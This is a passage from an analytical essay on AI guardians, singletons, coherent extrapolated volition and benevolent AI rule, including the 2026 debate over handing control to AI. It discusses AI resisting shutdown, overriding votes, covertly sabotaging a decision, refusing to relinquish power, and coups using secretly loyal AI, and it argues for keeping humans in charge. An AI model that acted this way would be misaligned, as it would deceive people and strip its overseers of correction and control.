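Even a perfectly aligned guardian would change what countries could get from each other. One commenter on Neyman's post pointed out that war is now the last resort when negotiations fail, and that much would depend on what replaced it.

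Suppose countries A and B are dividing unclaimed resources in space worth 100 points. If they fought, A would have a 70% chance of taking everything, and each would lose 20 points whatever the outcome. On average A would get 50 points from fighting (70 − 20), and B would get 10 (30 − 20). Neither will accept less than that in a deal, so A's share will be between 50 and 90.

With war off the table, the outcome depends on the guardian's rule for failed negotiations:

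| If A and B cannot agree | What they can each insist on |
|---|---|
| Neither may use the resources | Nothing, so any division is possible |
| Each gets half | 50 each |
| Shares follow population, and B has four times as many people | 20 for A, 80 for B |

The rule largely settles the dispute before anyone negotiates. On Earth, the founders could adopt existing borders and property, but they have no such starting point in space. A country that expects to lose from the rule might try to stop the guardian from being built. This is a problem for Neyman, who wants to leave the big questions for later, when people will be safer and have better advice. The commenter thinks the powers may still find a compromise, since they would gain so much from avoiding war, but they might have to settle some of the hardest questions first.

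### Judging disputes and watching everyone

The ban on invasion can be hard to apply. Another commenter asked what the watchman would do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. Beijing would call this law enforcement, while Taipei would call it an invasion. A government might also begin to massacre an ethnic minority, whose region then tries to secede. The duty to prevent genocide would require the watchman to act inside a sovereign state, and it might then have to decide whether the region is a new country.

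Neyman's methods for settling ambiguities would produce an answer, but not necessarily a fair one. A bargain weighted by power would favour China over Taiwan in almost every case. A panel would be only as impartial as the governments that appointed it. Powerful states have seldom deferred to neutral judges, even when they could have found some, so lack of trust may not be the main reason they refuse. Training might also give the AI opinions that nobody intended, and then it would not be neutral either.

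An AI could still be better than a human court in some ways. Nobody could bribe it, it would have no family to threaten, and the powers could test it on thousands of imaginary disputes before agreeing to it. These tests might reveal a bias early enough to correct it, and they might also show each government which cases it would lose.

Monitoring raises a similar problem. Neyman wants the watchman to observe no more than it needs to, and thinks even bioterrorism would not be very hard to detect. But if one person could make a dangerous virus in a garage, the watchman might have to look inside every garage. Another commenter proposed AI inspectors that search very widely, report only on weapons, and then have their memories erased. Unlike human inspectors, they would not remember any affair or political meeting they came across.

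People would have to trust that the inspectors worked like this. A government that promises to search homes only for bioweapons will later be tempted to search for other things, and the equipment will already be in place. The defence would have to be technical, so that no government could read the raw recordings or change what the inspectors reported. Abuse would then require breaking into the system, not just winning an election or passing a law. No one knows whether such a system can be built.

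### Shutdown, and the danger of stagnation

A guardian that anyone could easily switch off would be useless, because a country like Russia would switch it off before invading Poland. But if the guardian resists shutdown, it will also resist people who have found a serious mistake in it. Goertzel replies only "Oops" to an imagined critic who says that somebody might notice a fatal flaw shortly after the Nanny starts, when it is too late to undo.

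He gives better answers elsewhere, such as letting people get to know the system before giving it much power. The Nanny would also be instructed to stay open to the idea that it had misunderstood its goals, though he concedes that it might misunderstand that instruction too. An open, international project would make it harder for developers to install a secret override. Gradual testing seems the most useful of these, though a guardian that behaves well while people can still stop it might behave differently once they no longer can.

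A fixed end date would limit the damage from a mistake without requiring anyone's agreement at the time. But if every country knew that the guardian would shut down in 2150, they might start preparing for war in 2140 as far as the rules allowed, and threats of war would again affect negotiations. The date would also be too early or too late. If people learned to build a safe superintelligence after 20 years, Goertzel's Nanny could make them wait another 180. Goertzel doesn't mind this much, because they would be alive and comfortable in the meantime.

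Matolcsi's long pause has the opposite risk, that it might never end. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an EA Forum post, argues that developers probably couldn't prove their systems safe within decades, or perhaps even centuries. Computing power might also build up during a pause, so that ending it would cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and people might keep renewing the pause for fear of that jump. Bostrom would count permanent technological stagnation as an existential catastrophe.

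Matolcsi accepts the risk and suggests setting deadlines in advance. For example, AI development might resume after 100 years, and the first ship to colonise another star system might leave after 200 years unless 80% of the population voted against it. Progress would then resume if people did nothing. The deadlines would not help much if the rulers cared mostly about staying in power and could rewrite them. But even before the deadlines, a world with human-level AI could keep curing diseases and settling Mars. Matolcsi thinks that if later generations never felt ready for superintelligence, perhaps they should not build it.

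### Who would control the future

Neyman's guardian would be a singleton, since nobody could challenge it and it would control war, advanced AI and the settlement of space. It would make the final decisions on those matters, under rules people had written, and enforce them with its own weapons. Governments would keep control of taxes, schools, most laws and everything else. They could form a world government, as long as nobody forced a country to join. A guardian that only stopped invasions might be too narrow to count as a singleton.

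Few people would be able to change the guardian. If the major powers have to agree unanimously, any one of them can block a change, and most of humanity has no direct say. Suppose five powers consider retiring the guardian once every ten years, and each independently has a 50% chance of agreeing. The chance that all five agree is 1 in 32 each decade, or about 27% over a century. With ten powers, the chance over a century is about 1%. A less strict rule would let people correct mistakes sooner, but would also let a few governments remove the guardian in order to start a war.

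People already live under forces they cannot defeat. An unarmed citizen of a democracy could not overpower its army, yet citizens still have some control over their country. The army consists of citizens, who can refuse to fire on a crowd and who need food, pay and the good opinion of their families. A government that loses all of its soldiers' support falls. But a guardian made of chips and robots might not need anyone's support, and people's control over it would then depend entirely on its willingness to follow the amendment procedure.

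Chin and colleagues hold that control is the ability to set goals and achieve them. By that definition, an aligned guardian with a workable amendment rule could leave humanity in control, and perhaps in better control than today, since no invasion or engineered plague could end a country's plans. People would have limited their own choices on a few matters but could lift those limits. If the amendment rule were too strict for anyone ever to use, later generations would have lost control of war, AI and space to the people who wrote the specification, even if the AI never disobeyed.

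People could still gradually disempower themselves by relying on ordinary AI systems, and a guardian that watched only for invasions and weapons would have no reason to interfere. Enforced peace might make this less likely, because states would face less pressure to automate everything to keep up with their rivals. A guardian could prevent it directly only if its founders gave it authority over how people use AI at work and in government, and it would then be close to governing them.

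## A superintelligence that governs for humanity

An AI guardian would enforce a short list of rules that people had written. A superintelligence could instead govern by its own judgement of what is good for people. It would still be an aligned AI if its makers wanted it to pursue people's good and it did so. But it might refuse an order from its makers, or from a majority of humanity, because it expected the order to do harm.

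The makers would have to decide what "good for people" means before the AI took power. If they wrote down their own values, everybody else would have to live under those values, including any mistakes in them. The best-known proposal for avoiding this is more than twenty years old.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, starts with a man named Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is A, but his "volition" is B, because he would ask for B if he knew where the diamond was. An AI built to help Fred would take his volition into account.

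Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence to do this for all of humanity. It would model people's minds and predict what they would want if they changed in four ways:

- They know more, as when Fred learns where the diamond is.
- They think faster, so that they notice better ways of getting what they want.
- They are more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by the plan if his hatred faded. His volition does not include the murder.
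- They have "grown up farther together", so the AI also predicts how people would influence one another.

The result becomes less certain the further the AI extrapolates. Fred's volition might depend on chance events, contradict itself, or be so far from his present views that he could not understand it even with an explanation. If the extrapolation as a whole became too chaotic, the AI would have to stop and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess.

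"Coherent" means that the AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes mostly agreed. In an example from *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, nearly everyone would want to avoid being turned into paperclips, but people might never agree on pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips and leave pizza toppings alone. The strength and clarity of preferences would also count, so a weak, confused preference among 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one among 10%.

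Yudkowsky also suggested that the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons nobody today could follow, the AI might stop people from destroying all the cheesecake, but it shouldn't make them eat it. Within two days, he changed his mind about building in such rules because they might make a bad starting point too hard to replace.

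#### Leaving room for better values

Arbital discusses what would have happened if the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence and given it their own values. They might have told it to maximise glorious deaths in battle. Yudkowsky points out that Americans in 1800 would have found much of American life in 2000 disgusting, including some of its moral progress, and that later generations may be just as appalled by something people now consider normal.

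The programmers would therefore supply a question and let the AI work out humanity's answer, which might be a constitution, a legislature, a different AI or no AI at all. As people became wiser, their actual decisions would come closer to their volitions. Yudkowsky expected direct voting to take over, so he thought humanity would never hand its destiny to "an external god". But the change to voting depends on the AI agreeing that people are ready, and nobody else could judge whether it had waited too long.

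Another attraction is that people who disagree about values might agree on the method. Alice and Bob may have different values, but each expects the answer to favour them, or at least doesn't know that it won't, and neither can easily justify to a third person why the AI should follow only one of them. But a commenter on the Arbital entry doubts that equal weight for every living person is the obvious compromise. A rich person might want weight to depend on present influence, and somebody with many children might want to count future generations. Equal weight would also greatly reduce the influence of almost all the researchers, investors and regulators involved, who could build the AI or block it.

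Most people might also turn out to be selfish. Yudkowsky considered a world in which 80% of extrapolated humanity would let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them. He refused to rule this out with a bill of rights because he thought at least three of any ten rights he wrote down would be wrong. Instead, a "Last Judge" might review the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The makers could switch the AI off before its final launch but could not steer it. Arbital describes a more elaborate check, a yes-or-no vote on the result for everyone, based on the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. That would give the people who funded and built the AI a veto that nobody else had.

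#### Why Yudkowsky would not try it first

Arbital advises projects not to try coherent extrapolated volition before their second AI. The first should be a "Task AGI", which carries out limited jobs that people give it and could be used to get humanity out of immediate danger. An AI that pursues an open-ended goal by itself is harder to make safe. Coherent extrapolated volition is also an unusually complicated goal, since even a phrase like "know more" requires judgements about which changes to a mind are improvements. The AI would first have to learn what its makers meant by the instruction.

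A flaw that Thomas Cederborg found in one way of combining people's wishes shows how easily the details could go wrong. Suppose that representatives of everybody's extrapolated wishes bargain over the future, and that if they fail to agree, the AI makes one person dictator at random. Suppose also that 1% of people would sincerely like to create a hell for everyone else. If a heaven is worth 1 to the others and a hell −100, a failure to agree is worth at most

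0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

to them, which is slightly worse than getting nothing. The 1% could therefore demand the entire future in return for doing no harm. In a 2023 note in the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky accepted the objection. He added that anybody who might miss such a flaw, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to implement the scheme, and that unenhanced humans probably should not try it even with a long time to think.

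Using a Task AGI first also means trusting whoever controls it to keep a promise to give everyone an equal say later. Forethought's plan has the same problem, since it relies on the founders to keep their promise to negotiate permanent terms.

### How much people would notice

Coherent extrapolated volition is a method for choosing an AI's aims, and it leaves open how closely the AI would manage daily life. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that enforces background conditions and is otherwise nearly undetectable. AIs with many different aims could govern this way. Such an AI might even encourage variety among the people living under it if that served its goals.

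Yudkowsky guessed that humanity would choose something similar, with a few background rules that worked like laws of nature and that anyone could learn. Under today's rules, people grow old, weaken and die, which he would like to change. He wanted people to understand the new rules, but he did not want the AI to argue with people or show them its reasoning, since they might then stop working out their own philosophies.

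The physicist Max Tegmark describes several more intrusive rulers in his book *Life 3.0*. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises the book's twelve possible futures. In one, a "benevolent dictator" runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people know this and approve. In another, a "protector god" makes people as happy as it can, but intervenes only in ways that preserve their feeling of control and hides so well that many doubt it exists.

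Suppose a woman wants to climb a dangerous mountain alone. A benevolent dictator might forbid it, but she would know who had stopped her and could complain or try to persuade others that the rule was silly. A protector god might send bad weather every time she set out, and she would think she had been unlucky. Bostrom's enforcer would presumably let her climb, even at the risk of her life, because her death would not threaten anyone else's security.

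People would feel freest under the hidden ruler, or at least freer than under the benevolent dictator, but it would be the hardest of the three to resist because they could not organise against control they did not recognise. The benevolent dictator openly controls more of their lives, so they at least know what they would have to change.

Tegmark also asked readers which of the twelve futures they preferred and who should be in control if superintelligence arrives. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports the answers of the first 14,866 respondents. They chose to take a survey accompanying a book about AI, so their answers are a poor guide to what most people want. A 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults is better evidence of public opinion, though on a different question. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute,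 2025) reports that most of them opposed developing human-level AI until it was proved safe and controllable. People who hold that view could still welcome a benevolent AI ruler once that was proved.

### Whether kind rule disempowers people

If nobody could ever overrule or remove a ruling AI, people would no longer control their own future. They would seem to be disempowered by definition, however well they lived.

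A supporter of coherent extrapolated volition could reply that people's own wishes would guide the AI. Humanity might indeed achieve its goals better than ever before. But Chin and colleagues use "control" to mean both setting goals and achieving them, and here the AI would infer the goals instead of letting people set them. If it inferred them wrongly, it would treat people's protests only as further evidence to weigh. People would have some influence over how they were governed but would not be in charge, like a girl whose parents raise her according to what they carefully work out she will be grateful for at thirty.

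It therefore seems right to say that humans would be disempowered under an AI ruler they could not remove, even if it were kind. People who accept this still disagree about whether such disempowerment would be bad.

#### The welfare view

On the welfare view, a government is good if people's lives go well under it. By that standard, an AI that ended war and most disease would be better than any government in history, and people who refused its rule would be choosing millions of avoidable deaths. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reports that some supporters compare rule by AI with self-driving cars. They argue that people should drive far less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

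The comparison works best for tasks where people agree on what success means, and nearly everyone wants fewer crashes. A government also has to decide which results to aim for, such as whether a longer life is worth more than a freer and riskier one, and people can't settle that with accident statistics. Passengers can also stop using a car company that disappoints them, while people under a singleton would have no other government to move to.

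People may value running their own affairs, and a welfarist can count this as part of a good life. A benevolent AI would then leave them plenty to decide. The protector god is a harder case because it gives people the feeling of control without actual control. They have lost nothing if only feelings matter, but they are worse off than they think if it matters whether they really get what they want.

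#### The consent view

Under the consent view, the legitimacy of AI rule depends on whether people authorised it and can withdraw that authority. A patient who agrees to an operation gives a surgeon enormous power for a few hours, which is acceptable largely because the patient chose it and will wake up. AI rule would be similar if humanity voted to let an AI govern for twenty years and could then vote it out.

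People would have to give real consent to the AI's rule. A bare majority might not be entitled to hand over everyone else's future, and a vote in 2040 could hardly bind someone born in 2090. The AI might also be so persuasive that nearly anyone would agree after talking to it. Regular votes on renewal would help give later generations a say, but only if the AI accepted defeat.

Coherent extrapolated volition relies on what people *would* agree to, which is different from consent. Yudkowsky holds that in ordinary life, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. His reasons are that people are bad at predicting one another's volitions and too fond of meddling for others' "own good". A superintelligence might have neither fault, but Fred would have no independent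 way to know this, just as he has none with the politician.

#### The republican view

Philip Pettit is the best-known modern defender of an old idea in political philosophy called "republican" liberty. He holds that a person is unfree when somebody else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that power is never used. A slave whose kindly master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because the master could stop him at any time. By this standard, an AI that nobody can check dominates everyone, including people it never interferes with.

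A human master might turn cruel, but a perfectly aligned AI never would, which removes one of the dangers of having a master. People would still need the AI's permission to do what they liked, though, and it could misjudge what was good for them without being cruel.

The republican view allows some powerful rulers, because interference that people control is not domination. In Pettit's example, a drinker gives a friend the key to the drinks cupboard and asks the friend to return it only with a day's notice. The friend may refuse to return the key tonight, but the drinker is still in charge. Similarly, an AI could have great power to delay or restrain people without dominating them, if they had set the terms and could change them.

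The consent and republican views differ most over whether people may give up power permanently. If everybody on Earth knowingly voted to obey an AI forever, a supporter of consent might accept the result, though it would violate the condition that people can withdraw their consent. A republican would say that people had voted to be dominated.

In practice the welfare view may give similar advice. Even somebody who cares only about how well lives go should want a way to correct the AI if there is a serious chance that it has misunderstood what is good for people. So the three views give sharply different advice only when people can be almost certain that the AI is aligned. Much of the disagreement about benevolent rule is about whether anyone could be that certain.

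### A vote the ruler overrides

Suppose biologists design a fungus to wipe out the mosquitoes that carry malaria, and 60% of voters in a world referendum choose to release it. The ruling AI estimates a 20% chance that the fungus would spread to crops and cause a famine that killed a billion people. It also has a vaccine, which is safer but would take five years to distribute. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so about 3 million people would die during the wait, compared with 200 million on average if the fungus were released.

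On the welfare view, the AI should block the release unless the chance of famine is below 0.3%, so it would be right to intervene even if it had overestimated the risk more than sixtyfold. Most of the voters presumably wanted fewer deaths and were mistaken about how to get them, like Fred when he asked for the wrong box, so following their coherent extrapolated volition would probably also mean blocking the release.

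But if the AI blocks the release, there will be no famine whether or not the forecast was correct. People could not tell afterwards whether the AI had saved a billion lives or been far too cautious. They could check its record only on matters where it did not intervene, and those might be much easier to predict.

How the AI intervenes also matters, and the three views judge its options differently.

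| What the AI does | Welfare | Consent | Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns people but obeys the vote | Bad, if the forecast is sound | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Delays the release for a year, publishes its reasons and obeys a second vote | Good, if the second vote is likely to go the other way | Acceptable, if people had given it this power | Acceptable, if people can repeal the power |
| Blocks the release permanently | Good, if the forecast is sound | Acceptable only with prior authority that people can withdraw | Domination, if nobody can overrule it |
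| Secretly ruins the fungus so that it seems to have failed | Good, if the forecast is sound and the secret holds | Wrong, since nobody agreed to be deceived | Domination that people cannot even contest |

The delay looks like the best of these options for anyone unsure which view is right. It resembles the power of a second chamber in some parliaments, which can make the elected chamber reconsider but cannot block it permanently. The drawback is that voters might still release the fungus.

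People might fully understand the danger and still vote to accept it, perhaps because they wanted to solve one large problem without the AI. More information would not change such a vote, and an AI that overrode it would be replacing people's values with its own, or with the values it thought they should have.

The hardest vote for an AI ruler to obey would be a vote to remove it. The AI might sincerely and correctly predict that people would fight a terrible war without it. But if it steps down only when it agrees that doing so is safe, it still makes the final decision.

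### Power given and power taken

Whether a ruling AI has carried out a takeover depends on whether it seized control or people knowingly put it in charge, not on how it governs.

Even someone who cares only about results, and not about legitimacy, has reasons to distrust an AI that has seized power. It has shown that it will act against people's wishes when it thinks it knows better, so they have good reason to expect it to do so again. It has also denied them the chance to test it, limit its powers or agree on an end date before it took control.

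Most realistic cases would fall between all of humanity giving an AI power and the AI seizing it. A company might put its AI in charge of the world without asking anybody else. The AI would have obeyed its makers, so this would not be an AI takeover, but it would feel much the same to the other eight billion people. The original plan for coherent extrapolated volition has this problem. Everybody's wishes would count once the AI was running, but a small group of programmers would decide to run it. When somebody objected that the AI would be an outside solution to humanity's problems, Yudkowsky answered that the programmers and donors were human and could take moral responsibility for it, but most of humanity would still have no part in the decision.

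An AI might also persuade people to give it power. This would be a gift if the AI used true arguments that people could check, but closer to a seizure if it deceived them or exploited their weaknesses. An AI that was given power for twenty years and refused to return it would have seized power on the day its term ended, even if it did nothing new.

Suppose that ten years after a benevolent takeover, 90% of people say they are glad it happened. This would be good evidence that they were satisfied, but it would be proper authorisation only if a majority could have said no and been obeyed.

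### The argument over handover in 2026

By late 2026 this had become a public dispute within the AI industry. Its main term is "handoverism", the idea that people may serve their own interests best by putting aligned AIs in control. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, reports that Scott Alexander distinguishes this from "successionism", the view that AI should replace humans as rulers even at humans' expense. Alexander finds handoverism plausible and says that almost everyone in AI safety rejects successionism.

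Alexander describes several possible handovers, in which the AI's role ranges from night watchman to "God". He would accept the last if people were satisfied that the AI was fully aligned, and would ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit". The writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, doubts that anybody could establish that an AI was fully aligned. She also asks what democracy would mean in such a world and where most of humanity would have agreed to it. She treats *AI 2040*, the source of Plan A, as the most concrete account of a handover.

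Teslo met one developer at a large AI laboratory who did not want a benevolent AI to rule but saw no alternative once superintelligence existed, and thought it much better than extinction. Parekh reports her estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community outside the laboratories hold some version of handoverism, and that a higher share of people in core roles inside them do. She had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks, so the estimate is an informal impression.

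The companies' leaders disagree in public, though less than the headlines suggest. Mills reports that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that people will want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but that in many cases they will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. A spokesperson said that Amodei has often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

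By contrast, Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem* that Altman also rejected any future in which people only perform tasks that AI systems choose to reward. In a 2024 essay, Amodei had raised the similar possibility that AIs would distribute resources according to what they thought made sense to reward in humans.

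EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society’s Future* (2026) reports that all three executives want humans to keep authority over society's future. They differ over whether people might surrender it or become unable to use it. O'Shei thinks people are already becoming unable to use it. Programmers can refuse to use AI tools, for instance, but they will lose jobs and promotions to colleagues who use them. This seems exaggerated for 2026, since governments can still regulate those tools, but it is a fair warning that a company can defend human agency in principle while selling products that make it hard to exercise.

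People in this debate often confuse delegating tasks to an AI with giving it the power to decide what to delegate. Letting an AI diagnose diseases or drive cars leaves people free to take the job back, and a society could delegate a great many such tasks without losing control. Alexander's last option gives away the power to decide what to delegate. Someone could consistently favour delegating tasks in every field and still completely oppose giving up that power.

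### What would keep people in charge

In the strongest version of benevolent rule, the AI can make the final decision about anything it thinks important. It might enforce its decisions openly through strict rules, or quietly arrange the world so that people rarely want what it would forbid. Nobody can change or end its rule unless it agrees. With coherent extrapolated volition, humanity's extrapolated wishes could end its rule, but the AI itself would work out what those wishes were.

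For people to remain in charge of such an AI, at least five things would have to be true:

1. The AI obeys a proper decision to overrule or remove it, even when it is sure that the decision is a mistake.
2. People can find out what it is doing and why, which rules out a protector god.
3. It doesn't manage their opinions. Before a vote, they can hear the opposing case from people or AIs that it does not control.
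4. They could manage without it. If nobody else could run the hospitals and power stations, a vote to remove it would be an empty threat.
5. The power to overrule it belongs to humanity broadly. If only a small board had that power, the board would be in charge.

An AI that met these conditions would be more like an extremely capable civil service than a ruler. It could argue against releasing the fungus and delay its release, but it could not stop voters who insisted. Human control could therefore allow a catastrophe that the AI foresaw.

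There is still a good reason to start with an AI that people can remove. They could give it more power if it governed well for a century, but they could not take power back from an AI that had all of it from the start. Yudkowsky used the same reasoning when he preferred to start from humanity's shared volition instead of granting each person's volition separately, because people could move from the first arrangement to the second but could never move back.

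## The danger of a bad singleton, and the case for many powers

Power that nobody can take back is dangerous whoever holds it, and Bostrom made this the main objection to his own idea. He wrote that states can turn bad too, but if a singleton does, so does a whole civilisation, because "all the eggs are in one basket".

Today, a bad state's neighbours limit the harm it can do. Vietnam's army ended Khmer Rouge rule in Cambodia in 1979. Ten years later, so many East Germans left through Hungary that their government could not go on as before. China's leaders after Mao borrowed market policies from countries that had grown richer. A state that ruins its economy also falls behind and loses influence. None of these remedies would work against a bad singleton. Critics of a world state worry that its subjects could not emigrate, but a singleton would also have no rivals to invade it, overtake it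 or show its subjects a better way to live.

Japan offers a rough historical test. The Tokugawa shoguns kept out nearly all foreigners from the 1630s, and their regime survived for over two centuries. American warships forced the country open in 1854, and the shogunate fell fourteen years later. The shoguns were not totalitarians, and one case proves little, but their survival seems to have depended on outsiders leaving Japan alone.

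### Why the worst regimes ended

The economist Bryan Caplan studied the same question for much worse governments in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. A totalitarian government tries to remake human nature, using an all-embracing ideology, a single party, police terror, and control of the media, the army and the economy. Such governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the main ones didn't last long. Caplan asks whether totalitarian governments are inherently short-lived or whether the world was lucky.

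He thinks it was mostly luck. The Nazis faced no serious opposition at home, and only military defeat removed them. The Soviet Union and China became milder after Stalin and Mao died because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, not because their systems had become unsustainable. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping let peasants farm for themselves, and Gorbachev began reforms that he could not control.

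Parties full of committed believers promoted these men partly because senior officials had lost faith in their own system after seeing that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could prevent this loss of faith by cutting itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But it would then stop learning from abroad, and might fall so far behind that foreigners could overthrow it at little risk to themselves.

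A world totalitarian state would escape this dilemma. Its officials would have no better country to compare it with, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help it survive, since "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid all change that might weaken us". Caplan adds that Orwell's world of a few totalitarian superstates could also be stable, because every elite would look abroad and see the same misery. Having several powers is therefore a safeguard only if at least one of them is free or likely to become free.

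Caplan estimates the probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None (his overall estimate) | 5% |
| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap, and parents are free to use it as they like | 3% |
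| The same technology exists, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

He calls the estimate a guess, and he did not derive it from a model or data set. There is also little historical evidence, since the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell together and count as roughly one observation. The most informative part is the comparison between 0.1% and 25%, which shows how much of his worry comes from unification. The figures also imply that he gave the world at most about a one-in-five chance of uniting under one government, because a fifth of 25% is already the full 5%. He was not personally alarmed, and wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility that crusades against global warming or asteroids would end in totalitarianism.

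Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than today's arrangements do. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, and that the danger was what it might become later. He also thought that a country with a breakthrough in AI could not keep it to itself long enough to subjugate the others. This argument is less reassuring if AI greatly speeds up research, because even a short lead might then be decisive.

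### How AI could remove the causes of decline

Caplan thinks better surveillance would not have saved the Soviet Union, because jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the population afraid, and the threat came from secret sceptics inside the party. He feared technologies that could expose such sceptics or keep them from emerging, such as brain scans and genetic screening, and medicine that could keep a ruler alive. He thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if they had stayed in perfect health.

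AI could solve the same problems without any advance in biology. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), a paper in Forethought's collection, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an institution run by AGI could pursue almost any fixed set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

| What weakened past regimes | What AI could change |
|---|---|
| The ruler died, and the successor believed less | AI systems do not age, and could keep serving the founder's aims |
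| Officials and soldiers stopped obeying | AI could replace them, and the regime could test each system before using it |
| Each generation reinterpreted the ideology | The regime could compare its AIs with an exact copy of the original |
| The economy depended on people who might strike or revolt | Machines could do the work |

Digital storage makes the third of these changes possible. Suppose the regime keeps three copies of its founding instructions, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an error at a given point between checks. If the regime corrects each point by majority vote, an error survives only when at least two copies are wrong at the same point. The chance of that is about three in a million, or about one in a hundred million with five copies. More copies in distant places would also protect the instructions from fires and earthquakes.

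An exact copy of a text doesn't settle what it means. Instructions from 2050 might be useless for a dispute in 2900 about something nobody had imagined. The paper's solution is to preserve minds as well as words. If the regime stored an AI that had understood the founder's intentions, or a detailed emulation of the founder's brain, it could restart that mind centuries later and ask what the founder meant. It could then reset the mind to keep experience from gradually changing its opinions.

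This shows only that permanent rule may become possible. It requires aligned AI, since a misaligned one would entrench goals other than the dictator's. Rulers might also choose not to lock in their goals, so that they could change their minds later. A regime would also have to first gain power over the whole world, or at least enough that no outsider could threaten it. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* doesn't consider this outcome particularly likely, because of the technical difficulties and the resistance a regime would meet. But it warns that totalitarians could capture institutions created to monitor dangerous technologies.

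An AI-enabled coup is a quicker route to a bad singleton. The LessWrong post *Here Are The Pathways* lists several mechanisms, including AI secretly loyal to a particular person and AI that its makers have successfully aligned to bad values. Audits might find a hidden loyalty before an army starts using the AI, but they would not stop an AI that openly and reliably serves a tyrant.

### Whether the cure could be worse than the disease

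Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* that a global government would probably raise existential risk overall. He criticizes the surveillance state that Bostrom described as a possible protection against technologies that let a few people cause mass destruction. Such a state would have to stay in power for centuries to do its job, so it would have reasons to crush dissent, blame unpopular groups for its failures and suppress any invention that might create a rival. Removing borders would not end mass killing, since many of the deadliest events in history were states killing or starving their own subjects.

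The state would also need dangerous technology itself. It would want advanced AI to watch everyone and probably nuclear weapons to deter rebels, and it would have an incentive to look for more. Having the power to solve a coordination problem also wouldn't guarantee the will to use it. Many governments could stop subsidising fossil fuels within their own borders but don't, because the beneficiaries are better organised than the losers. A world government could spread the cost of such favours over billions more people, who would notice it even less.

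Another reason a bad government might make other dangers worse, according to Caplan, is that its officials are afraid to report bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But Stalin also built an atomic bomb very quickly by making it the country's top priority. A totalitarian singleton might be slow to notice an engineered plague but deal with it quickly once it took the threat seriously.

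Tabarrok instead proposes speeding up technology in general, because new inventions can protect against the dangers of old ones. Suppose a recipe for a deadly virus becomes public ten years before a good vaccine, and the chance of an attack is 2% a year. The chance of an attack before the vaccine arrives is then about 18%. If all research went twice as fast, the gap would be five years and the chance about 10%. The next dangerous recipe would also arrive sooner, but each would be a threat for half as long.

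This works only if every danger has an antidote and people can deploy it as fast as they invent it. Faster research doesn't speed up the factories and clinics that have to make and deliver a vaccine. Readers also objected that the essay exaggerates what Bostrom recommended, and they have a point, since he described the benefits of surveillance without endorsing it overall. Tabarrok's argument is strong against a state that watches everybody and controls all research, but much weaker against a singleton that does neither. He himself sees some merit in international monitoring of nuclear weapons and other especially dangerous technologies.

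In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Robin Hanson worries about a world government that works well. He doubts that existing forms of government could manage a whole world for long, but he expects futarchy, a system he invented, to be far more competent. Under futarchy, people choose measurable goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. A world futarchy with the wrong goal could be a disaster. If people told it to preserve itself and keep residents happy, it might block every rival while the population slowly and comfortably shrank towards extinction.

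*Dangers of Competent Governance* gives Hanson's reason for expecting such a decline. He thinks that weak government may have helped in the past by leaving cultures to compete, which eliminated harmful habits. Strong government would make places with good goals do much better and places with bad goals do much worse. Hanson expects this variety to be beneficial in the long run, after a possibly painful transition, but a singleton would lack it because it has only one set of goals. His view that modern cultures are drifting into dysfunction is controversial, but the general point that a competent government is only as safe as its aims doesn't depend on it.

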